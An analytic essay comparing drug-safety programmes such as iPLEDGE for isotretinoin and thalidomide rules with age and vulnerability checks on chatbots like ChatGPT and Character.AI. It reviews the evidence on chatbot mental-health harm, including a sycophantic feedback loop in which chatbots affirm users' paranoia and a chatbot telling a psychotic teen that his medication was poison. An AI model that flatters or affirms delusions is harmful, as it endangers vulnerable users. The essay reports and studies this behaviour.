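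The figures measure how often distressed people use ChatGPT, not how often it harms them. The 0.15% in the first row would be the same whether ChatGPT talked half of those 1.2 million people out of a suicide plan or pushed half of them closer to one, because a person counts as soon as the sign appears.

Any product this popular will also have many users with mental disorders. About one in seven people worldwide met the criteria for a mental disorder in 2021 (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*). If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, more than 100 million of them would have a disorder even if ChatGPT did not affect anyone's mental health.

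Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, though they write that the first "converges with" the second. Theirs counts patients whose notes, over more than three years, link a chatbot to worse psychosis, while OpenAI's counts users who show possible signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause.

OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. But the quality of replies is only a proxy for how users fare, and experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. Clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

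### Audits with simulated users

Outside researchers can also test chatbots' replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Other AI models scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania scored worst, and scores worsened as conversations went on. Simulated users with no such vulnerability got safer replies to the same kinds of request.

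The chatbots' scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, about 1, followed by GPT-5 at about 3. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores are not estimates of how often real users get bad replies. They are more useful for comparing models and finding the kinds of conversation that go wrong.

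*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) reports 75 conversations between 25 chatbots and an investigator posing as a teenager facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had produced each conversation, judged 83.3% of those with general-purpose chatbots appropriate, but only 22.2% of those with companion chatbots. The sample was small, but a gap that wide suggests that a teenager denied access to ChatGPT could easily end up using a worse chatbot.

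### Does the chatbot cause the harm?

The leading theory is a feedback loop between user and chatbot. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies. People tend to like agreement, so the training makes chatbots more agreeable.
2. A user mentions a suspicion, say that colleagues are plotting against them, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable.
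3. The user becomes more certain and says so.
4. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, including the user's new certainty, so that reply is likely to go further.

A friend would probably object at some point, but an isolated user may have nobody who will, and growing attached to the chatbot can isolate them more.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other, with one playing a user with some degree of paranoia. Across 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This supports the theory's account of chatbots, but a simulated user can't show that human beliefs shift the same way.

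The reverse explanation is that becoming ill makes people use chatbots more. Mania makes people talkative and keeps them up at night, when a chatbot may be the only listener available. Someone with a growing delusion may prefer a listener that doesn't argue. Long chats would then be an early symptom of the illness. Olisaeloka and colleagues accept that this is plausible, and so is a mixture, in which illness leads to heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. Sleep loss, drugs or loneliness could also cause both the illness and the heavy use.

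Most surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and reports that dependent use is associated with symptoms of mental illness, but that association would be expected under any of these explanations. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for the bad outcomes.

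*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the many who dropped out. But users had chosen companionship themselves, and some may have turned to it because their lives were already getting worse.

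*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Causation is unproven, but chatbots have probably made some people worse. When a chatbot tells a psychotic teenager that his medication is poison and he stops taking it, the conversation probably made a difference. It is much harder to say how many of the people who got worse would have become just as ill anyway, and *p* in the rule depends on that number.

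### What trials and surveys say about benefit

Randomised trials avoid the causation problem, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. The best-known trial tested Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers built specifically for therapy. According to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used it for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among the depressed participants who used it. That figure probably overstates Therabot's effect, because people often join a trial at a low point and some would have improved without it.

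Pooled results are more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. Depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and anxiety did not improve significantly. But eight of the ten chatbots chose from existing replies instead of generating new ones, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found a similar average effect, but the plausible range included no effect.

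Chatbot use isn't always linked to more loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a student well-being app called Flourish, loneliness fell faster among students with the app than among those without it.

In the trial most relevant to general-purpose chatbots, Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment among 147 adults over three weeks. Both chatbots lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no treatment, and neither was clearly better than the other. Scores on a second depression scale and measures of anxiety and well-being did not change significantly. The comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment was exploratory, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they rated themselves. This small trial is therefore weak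 evidence that a chatbot with no approved use can help with depression.

Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events, but their ChatGPT group had 60 people, too few to reliably detect rare harm. If none of *n* people is harmed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5% for a group of 60. A trial would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000. Natalizumab's trials missed PML before approval in much the same way. The chatbot trial was also much shorter than natalizumab's trials, and it excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, who may be among those most at risk.

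Surveys of everyday use include such people. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic and found that 30.1% had used a chatbot for their mental health. Those users mostly rated the experience positively. But of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot in one, and 82 of those had found it unhelpful, though not necessarily harmful. The sample may also overrepresent bad experiences, since people whom a chatbot had helped enough might never have come to the clinic.

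Many people have little else to turn to. Fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries, and waits average more than three months, according to research that Kuta and colleagues cite. This suggests that *w*, the value of what people would use instead, is often low, though it doesn't show that chatbots fill the gap. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that some people in crisis avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. It argues that cutting off a conversation at such a moment may itself be harmful.

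### Are the people at risk a recognisable group?

A restricted programme has to remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, so screening people before they get access would work best if those at risk were easy to recognise and gained little from the product.

Several features recur in case reports, including past mental illness, isolation, lost sleep, drug use and very long conversations. But past mental illness is a very broad criterion for exclusion. Of the 28 patients in Bergson and colleagues, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, so excluding everyone with that history would have excluded nearly all of them. It would also have excluded many others, since the medical centre had about 7,700 mental health patients for every documented case. Excluding only people already diagnosed with psychosis would have missed the 17 patients in their first episode.

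Suicide is no easier to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years.

A gatekeeper may also not know that a user is at risk. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If access had required her therapist's approval, she might well have received it. The warning signs were in the conversation, but whether software can detect such signs accurately enough is a separate question.

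It's less clear whether the people at risk are also the ones who benefit most. The trials found benefit mainly for depression, while many of the clinical cases involve psychosis or mania. If that pattern holds, limiting use during psychosis or mania would lose little of the benefit measured in trials. The tradeoff is harder for suicidal and lonely users. Someone with no therapist and nobody to call may gain the most from a chatbot's patient replies, and may also be in the most danger if those replies affirm that things are hopeless. In the study by Diel and colleagues, 39 of the patients who had used a chatbot in a crisis found it helpful and 82 did not. A rule that barred people in crisis would have excluded both groups.

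## Checking patients before each prescription: isotretinoin and thalidomide

Pregnancy is much easier to detect than a risk of suicide or psychosis, so checking each user is far more practical for isotretinoin and thalidomide than for AI. Isotretinoin is the acne drug that the iPLEDGE programme covers, and thalidomide is now mainly a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Both drugs cause severe birth defects, but only if a patient is pregnant while taking the drug or conceives soon after stopping. A doctor can check for pregnancy with a cheap and accurate test.

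The evidence of harm is also unusually strong. *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* (Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari, 2023) compared ten drugs with American safety programmes to prevent birth defects. Only isotretinoin and thalidomide were rated in a standard reference database as having a high risk supported by excellent evidence. For six of the others, the size of the risk was undetermined.

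The harm here falls on the child, so patients have a weaker argument that the danger is theirs to accept than multiple sclerosis patients had with natalizumab.

### How iPLEDGE controls one patient's supply

Every doctor, pharmacy, wholesaler and patient who handles isotretinoin has to register with iPLEDGE, and that includes male patients. The manufacturers run the programme jointly as the Isotretinoin Product Manufacturer Group (IPMG). In IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), a woman who could become pregnant went through these steps:

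1. She takes a pregnancy test, which must be negative. She signs consent forms and agrees either to use two forms of contraception at once or to abstain from sex. Her doctor then enrols her.
2. She waits 30 days. This gives contraception time to work, and it gives a pregnancy too recent for the first test time to become detectable.
3. She takes a second test during the first five days of her period. Her doctor enters the negative result and confirms that she has had counselling.
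4. She logs in, answers questions about the drug's risks and names her contraceptive methods.
5. Her pharmacist asks the system for an authorisation. If any earlier step is missing, the system refuses it.
6. She collects at most 30 days' supply, within seven days of giving the sample for the second test.

There are no refills, so she repeats the test, counselling, quiz and authorisation every month. A course usually lasts five or six months, and she has to continue contraception for a month afterwards. Until the rules changed in 2026, a woman who missed her first seven-day window also had to wait at least 19 days from her last test before taking another. The wait was meant to keep her from starting the drug at the most fertile point in her cycle.

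The pharmacist's authorisation is the main difference from earlier programmes, which had much the same requirements but could not enforce them. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006) describes these programmes. From 1988 the manufacturer, Roche, told doctors to require a pregnancy test and two forms of contraception. In a voluntary survey, 99% of women remembered being told to avoid pregnancy, but 36% had not had a pregnancy test before starting treatment.

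In 2002 Roche introduced a programme called SMART, under which pharmacists could fill a prescription only if it carried a yellow sticker. The doctor attached the sticker to confirm that the patient had met the requirements. Most women remembered the sticker, but 34% of those who could become pregnant had not had both required tests. Nobody checked whether doctors gave stickers only to eligible patients. iPLEDGE, which became mandatory in March 2006, replaced the sticker with a central record that the pharmacist must consult.

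### Pregnancies the test can and cannot prevent

The clearest evidence for the check is a count of women it stopped from starting the drug. IPMG reported that in iPLEDGE's first 16 reporting years, at least 516 women tested negative for pregnancy at first, then positive after the 30-day wait. The true number may be higher, since doctors did not have to report these pregnancies until December 2021. Some of the women would probably have realised they were pregnant in time anyway, but a programme with one test, or with two tests and no wait, would have missed many of them.

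Most exposed pregnancies, however, begin after treatment has started. In the ten months to December 2021, the second test before treatment detected 33 pregnancies, while 184 other patients had pregnancies that exposed, or may have exposed, the fetus to isotretinoin. On those figures, the test prevented about 15% of exposures. This is close to an older estimate from SMART that 13% of exposed pregnancies existed before treatment began. Under SMART, another 32% occurred in the month after treatment ended, when patients no longer needed anything from the pharmacy.

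A monthly pregnancy test during treatment can only shorten an exposure. The median exposure was 16.5 days in the 124 of the 184 pregnancies for which IPMG had data on its length. Stopping early is still sensible, but even brief exposure carries a high risk of birth defects. Steven Feldman, a dermatologist who contributed a dissenting view to the debate in Abroms and colleagues, wondered whether frequent testing might make some patients careless by suggesting that catching a pregnancy early prevents the damage. Feldman offered no data for this, but was right that tests don't prevent conception. iPLEDGE relies on contraception for that, and can require patients to promise to use it but can't observe whether they do.

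### Why the pregnancy rates disagree

IPMG reports fewer than 1 pregnancy a year per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant and had received at least one authorisation. The rate has been that low since at least programme year 12, which began in March 2017.

Researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system that both insures and treats its members, found a higher rate of exposed pregnancies in iPLEDGE's first two years. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, followed 8,344 women through 9,912 courses of treatment between 2004 and 2008, and used medical charts to confirm each exposed pregnancy. The rate was 2.67 per 1,000 courses under iPLEDGE, compared with 3.11 under SMART, the earlier programme.

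That difference could easily be chance, because the study found only 29 exposed pregnancies in total. Its main estimate was a 24% lower risk under iPLEDGE, with a plausible range from 64% lower to 61% higher. So the results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. The study was too small to show that iPLEDGE added nothing to SMART, although it is sometimes cited as showing this.

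Canada's isotretinoin programme asks for written consent, two negative pregnancy tests before treatment and two forms of contraception, but it is voluntary and nobody monitors compliance. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* describes a study of four provinces that found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during 102,308 courses of treatment, or 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses, depending on how the researchers defined pregnancy.

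| Programme | Source of the count | Pregnancies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| US, voluntary, from 1988 | Company survey of volunteers, then a later study (Abroms and colleagues) | 3.4, then 2.8 (courses) |
| US, SMART | Kaiser medical charts (Shin and colleagues) | 3.11 (courses) |
| US, iPLEDGE | Kaiser medical charts (Shin and colleagues) | 2.67 (courses) |
| US, iPLEDGE, since 2017 | Reports to the programme (IPMG) | under 1 (patients, each year) |
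| Canada, voluntary | Health records in four provinces | 1.8 to 3.6 (courses) |

Apart from IPMG's figure, the rates are fairly similar, although the programmes range from voluntary advice to a central system that can block any prescription. The studies covered different women in different years, so this doesn't prove that enforcement makes no difference. But it suggests that IPMG's figure is low partly because of how it counts pregnancies. The programme records a pregnancy when someone enters a positive test, gives pregnancy as the reason for stopping treatment, or contacts the registry. If a woman has an early miscarriage or an abortion and stops coming, her pregnancy may never be recorded. The Kaiser researchers could find such pregnancies in medical records.

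IPMG also may have overstated the contrast with Canada. It quoted a rate of 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 women during treatment, while the other account of the same Canadian study gives 3.1 to 6.2. The rate reaches 24.9 only when follow-up is extended by up to 42 weeks, the length of a full pregnancy.

Reports to the FDA suggest that pregnancies on isotretinoin became less common but continued. The agency received 6,740 such reports between 1997 and 2017. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening*, reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE became mandatory, and ranged from 218 to 310 annually after 2011. The peak may partly reflect better reporting, since iPLEDGE set up a single pregnancy registry that year. Teenage pregnancies were also falling nationally, and more women were using long-acting contraception, so iPLEDGE can't account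 for all of the later decline.

Sources also disagree about the pregnancy rate these reports imply. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* gives a peak of 6.5 pregnancies per 1,000 in iPLEDGE's first year and 3 to 5 per 1,000 a year afterwards, several times IPMG's figure. Both rates are based on reported pregnancies, so the difference probably comes mostly from the number of women each calculation divides by.

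### The missing comparison with no programme

Nobody knows how many pregnancies there would be among isotretinoin patients without any controls, because the drug has carried a pregnancy warning since it went on sale in 1982. Successive programmes have added further precautions.

IPMG cites the rate of 45 unintended pregnancies a year per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44, but acknowledges that a direct comparison isn't possible. Women on isotretinoin know that the drug damages fetuses and have agreed to avoid pregnancy, so many would take more care than the average woman even if they weren't asked to on a website.

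Women taking other acne drugs make a better comparison group. American insurance claims from 2006 to 2015 cover 84,204 women who started isotretinoin and 473,167 who started doxycycline or minocycline, which are antibiotics whose labels advise against use in pregnancy. They also cover 422,318 women who used antibiotic creams or gels with no known risk to a fetus. The rates below are conceptions per 1,000 women per year of treatment.

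| Treatment | Controls | All ages | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin | iPLEDGE | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Doxycycline or minocycline | Label warning | 25.2 | 4.6 |
| Antibiotic creams or gels | None | 57.6 | 5.5 |

After adjustment for age, earlier contraceptive use and other differences, the rate on isotretinoin was 77% lower than on doxycycline or minocycline. But some of that gap arises because women who hope to conceive have good reason to choose another drug. Such choices probably also explain much of the difference between the other two groups, who used prescription contraception about equally often.

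Teenagers are a fairer test, because few of them are planning a pregnancy. Their pregnancy rate was still 63% lower on isotretinoin than on doxycycline or minocycline, though the difference was only about 3 per 1,000. So the warnings, counselling, tests and locked prescriptions together probably prevent pregnancies. We still don't know how much the lock adds to the warnings and counselling, and the Kaiser and Canadian figures are consistent with it not adding much.

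### Lost prescriptions and a failed website

Prescriptions of isotretinoin to females aged 13 to 45 fell after iPLEDGE began, according to *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*. Contraceptive use among women taking the drug also rose slightly at first, but the increase did not continue.

Whether the drop in prescriptions harmed patients depends on who stopped getting the drug. Severe acne can scar people for life, and for some of those who stopped, every other treatment had probably failed. But many earlier prescriptions seem to have gone to people with milder acne than the drug is approved for, as Abroms and colleagues noted, and those people had other options. Abroms and colleagues also warned that people could easily buy isotretinoin online without a prescription. Those buyers get no pregnancy test, and a pregnancy among them may never appear in the programme's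 statistics.

Central control also created a single point of failure. In December 2021 IPMG moved iPLEDGE to a new website and call centre because the company running the old system had decided to stop. The two systems' user data did not merge properly, and the encrypted passwords could not be transferred. Patients, doctors and pharmacists were locked out, and calls overwhelmed the new centre. Pharmacists could not dispense the drug without an authorisation, so men lost access too, although the pregnancy check did not apply to them.

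The FDA had limited power to fix this. In January 2022 it reported on its page of running updates, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, that it had proposed two temporary solutions and that IPMG had said they were not feasible to introduce quickly. By then, a month after the launch, most users had their accounts back, but many problems remained. This was a known weakness, since the original 2006 launch had also run into technical faults and poor telephone support.

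### The 2026 changes

In March 2023, FDA's advisers met to consider which of iPLEDGE's burdens were worth keeping. IPMG offered to reduce paperwork, particularly for patients who can't become pregnant, but defended both waiting periods. The 19-day wait had caught 12 pregnancies in almost five years. IPMG also opposed home pregnancy tests, which FDA had allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic, because patients might misread or falsify the results. In a survey IPMG cited, 56% of clinicians also worried about deception.

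FDA sided with the manufacturers on the 30-day wait and against them on most of the rest. It ordered changes in November 2023 and approved them in February 2026. They were due to start on 8 August, but FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026) moved the date to 15 November to allow more testing of the system, presumably with 2021 in mind. The main changes scheduled for that date are these:

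- Doctors may let patients test at home during and after treatment. Tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting.
- A woman who misses her seven-day window can take another test immediately, without the 19-day wait.
- Doctors no longer have to document counselling every month for patients who can't become pregnant.

The iPLEDGE changes added some work for pharmacies. According to *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026), a notice from NCPA, the association of independent pharmacies, staff who dispense isotretinoin need training every year, and the pharmacist must enter the prescriber's identification number before dispensing to someone who can't become pregnant.

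The new rules are strictest before treatment, when testing is most useful, because a false result then could lead to an exposure that the programme would otherwise have prevented. A false result in the third month would prolong an exposure that had already begun. Home testing was also a smaller change than it seems, because FDA had tolerated it since the pandemic.

The 2023 order also dropped the registry's aim of documenting each pregnancy's outcome, a change that is harder to defend. Following pregnancies is intrusive, and many patients are lost to follow-up, but without that record it will be harder to tell whether looser testing leads to more affected births.

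### Thalidomide under tight and loose control

Thalidomide's American rules are stricter than isotretinoin's. *Trends in Use and Evidence of Adherence to Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2024) reports that a woman who could become pregnant needs two pregnancy tests before starting the drug and weekly tests in the first month. Men must use condoms, because the drug may pass into semen. FDA ordered lighter rules in November 2026 but set no deadline for them. OncLive reports that the existing requirements stay in force until the agency approves the companies' proposals.

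Brazil controlled thalidomide more loosely, and doctors there were still recording babies with the drug's characteristic limb defects in the 2000s. Most countries had withdrawn thalidomide in the early 1960s, after it caused thousands of birth defects worldwide, but Brazil kept using it for a painful complication of leprosy. Brazil had rules against giving it to women who might become pregnant, but patients sometimes shared tablets with relatives who didn't know the danger.

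The United States would probably have had fewer thalidomide births than Brazil even with the same rules, because different patients take the drug in the two countries. The main American use is for multiple myeloma, and few women with that disease are young enough to become pregnant. Brazil uses the drug for leprosy, which affects many younger women.

Regulators don't always apply strict rules where they would help most. Brown and colleagues point out that in 2021 mycophenolate, which prevents rejection of transplanted organs and is known to harm human fetuses, was subject only to recommendations, not requirements. They also question why women taking isotretinoin or thalidomide must use a second method of contraception if they have an intrauterine device, since doctors usually tell patients that the device is enough.

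### What made the check workable

Birth defects from these drugs require a pregnancy, so withholding the drug from patients who correctly test positive excludes almost nobody who could have taken it safely. In terms of the earlier rule, testing removes some of the harm and almost none of the benefit. Most of the lost benefit comes from the waits, visits and paperwork around the test, so FDA could loosen those requirements and keep the test.

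A clinic's pregnancy test is also much more reliable than a patient's promise to use contraception, because it doesn't depend on her honesty. Only about half the women on isotretinoin in the insurance data had any prescription contraception during treatment. Others may have relied on condoms or abstinence, but in one survey about 19% of patients who had chosen abstinence over hormonal contraception reported having sex during treatment. Most exposures begin after the patient has started the drug, so the programme is weakest where it relies on what patients say about contraception.

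Someone must also be able to refuse to supply the product. Although doctors knew the rules in 1988 and 2002, about a third of women still missed a required test. Under iPLEDGE, pharmacists can't dispense the drug without authorisation, but this works only as long as patients can't easily get it elsewhere.

A negative pregnancy test also stays informative throughout the seven days a patient has to collect the drug, and a 30-day supply limits how long the patient can keep taking it before the next test. A monthly check would miss most of a risk that could appear and pass within an afternoon.

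Finally, a woman with acne can usually wait for treatment without serious harm. A false positive means another test and perhaps a few weeks' delay, and if she is pregnant she can start the drug after the birth. Delay is more serious for someone with multiple myeloma, whose cancer may progress in the meantime. But few of those patients can become pregnant, so the check seldom holds up their treatment.

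## Checking chatbot users by age or vulnerability

Just as some drug programs require a pregnancy test, a chatbot company could screen its users, mainly for age and mental vulnerability. It could check age with a passport, but no document shows whether someone is suicidal or losing touch with reality.

A moral argument also supports age checks. Adults with multiple sclerosis could accept natalizumab's risk for themselves, and few people think a 14-year-old can do the same with a chatbot. But age only roughly predicts who is at risk. Many of the people in the lawsuits and case reports were adults, so much of the harm would remain even with a perfect age check.

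### Four ways to establish age

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which the user enters a date of birth and the company accepts it without checking, so it stops only children who answer truthfully. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that people can also talk to Google's Gemini without an account, and therefore without stating an age.

An identity document ties a user's claimed age to an official record. The checking company can compare the photo on it with a live selfie, so a teenager can't simply borrow a parent's driving licence. This method should give few wrong results for people who complete the check. But some people have no identity document, and others won't upload one to use a chatbot.

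Software can also estimate age from a face. In tests published in 2024 by the US standards agency NIST, the most accurate programs were wrong by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 13-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company can require an estimated age well above 18, such as 25, which keeps out more teenagers but also makes more young adults prove their age another way, such as with a passport.

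The fourth method predicts age from behaviour, so the user doesn't have to do anything. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company's software uses how long an account has existed, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics they talk about. The software will probably be least accurate for new accounts, because they have little behaviour to analyse.

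OpenAI combines all four methods:

1. People who give an age between 13 and 17 go straight into the teen version of ChatGPT.
2. The software estimates the age of other users, including those who gave an adult date of birth.
3. If it suspects that someone is under 18, it moves the account to the teen version and sends an email. The person can keep using ChatGPT.
4. An adult can reverse the move with a selfie or an identity document, depending on the country. An outside company, Persona, does the check and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images.

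If the software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult has a reason and a way to correct the mistake, but a teenager mistaken for an adult usually has no reason to report it.

### How often age prediction is wrong

OpenAI's January announcement gave no error rates. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At times, the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would get the adult version.

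A 12% error rate is easier to accept when the two versions differ only in how they handle sensitive topics than when the adult version includes erotic chat. OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic chat, and its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it, partly because they expected minors to get access. The company postponed the feature indefinitely in March 2026.

Age detection also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were being placed in the teen version and resented having to prove their age. The complaints don't show how often this happens, but the rate strongly affects what share of flags are correct. Suppose 100,000 of every 1,000,000 users are under 18, roughly ChatGPT's proportion. A system that misses 12% of them correctly flags 88,000. If it also flags 1% of the 900,000 adults, that adds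 9,000 false flags, and 91% of all flags are correct. If it flags 5% of adults, that adds 45,000 false flags, and 66% are correct.

### Character.AI removes a feature for minors

In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat with its fictional characters for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025). It first limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The full restriction took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Teenagers kept other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

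Character.AI planned to identify users under 18 by combining its own age model with outside tools such as Persona. Child safety advocates praised the age limit, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about whether the age checks would work.

The case for refusing minors is stronger for Character.AI than for ChatGPT. In a small test by Brewster and colleagues, companion chatbots responded far worse to a simulated teenager in trouble than general-purpose chatbots did. A teenager who moves from a companion chatbot to ChatGPT is probably safer and can still get help with homework. But one who moves to a less careful companion app could be worse off, and Character.AI can't control where the teenagers it refuses go.

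### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI changed its product for minors instead of barring them. On 18 August 2026 it launched a teen version, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version reduces graphic, sexual and other sensitive content, reminds users to take breaks, and steers them toward working through their homework. Under OpenAI's rules, it should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents can link their accounts to set hours of use and receive some safety alerts.

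Other companies have different rules for minors. Koh reports that Anthropic requires every user to register, looks for signs that a user is under 18 and disables the accounts it identifies. Google lets teenagers use Gemini with safeguards, but these apply only to registered users.

Once a company has sorted its users by age, it can easily add further restrictions. On 30 October, OpenAI said that it would limit practical information about weapons for teenagers even when a question seems harmless (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). The company expected to start within weeks, and teenagers would still be able to ask about preventing violence (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026). This rule mainly protects people other than the user. A 16-year-old who hunts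 with their family may get a worse answer about a rifle than an adult would, and any adult misclassified as a teenager will get the same answer.

### The October 2026 test

The most detailed outside test of the teen version is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media. The institute's researchers tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then reran the same prompts after the launch. After running more than 4,000 prompts, they rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safer.

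Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. The prompts suggested a young user, with subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, but ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

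This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure. The tests don't establish an error rate for real teenagers, though. They used far fewer accounts than prompts, and the adults pretending to be 13 may have used ChatGPT at different times of day than a schoolchild would, or in other ways that the software associates with adults. Still, a system that can't act on a plain statement of age is missing the easiest evidence available. After the institute's tests, OpenAI said in its October announcement that it had improved the system to use signals that emerge as people use ChatGPT.

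Results for accounts that did have the teen version were mixed. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But where the institute's clinical reviewers thought a reply should mention a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 23% of cases, down from 33% before the launch. It recommended a specific medical or mental health professional in 58%, down from 68%. Both declines may reflect other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT over the summer. The figures also measure only the replies, not whether any teenager fared worse.

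OpenAI disputed the report, saying that most of the testing may have been done before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain some missing alerts to parents, although Fowler writes that alerts also failed well after the activation period. It doesn't explain why accounts registered to adults never switched, because age prediction doesn't depend on a parent linking an account. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, so the harsh rating is unlikely to be a favour to its funder. But the institute also advocates stricter rules, and it set the pass marks.

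### Should age checks be mandatory?

Companies can currently choose how hard to look for minors. Koh argues that governments should make age checks compulsory, because otherwise young people will move to whichever chatbot has the fewest restrictions. Singapore already requires app stores to use identity documents, credit cards, face scans or patterns of use to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps.

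Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) favours banning minors from companion chatbots, just as regulators keep harmful medical products off the market. It treats the harm as established, though the evidence doesn't support that much certainty. But it also argues that children should form human relationships before artificial ones, which doesn't depend on proving that chatbots cause suicide, and a society might reasonably restrict a 12-year-old's access on that basis without waiting for a clinical trial.

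One objection to compulsory age checks is privacy. Under OpenAI's current system, the people who have to prove their age are mostly adults whom the software has mistaken for minors. A compulsory check would cover everyone, so with one user in ten under 18, nine adults would have to prove their age for every minor. Persona's seven-day deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but it may not reassure someone who is about to tell a chatbot something they have told nobody else.

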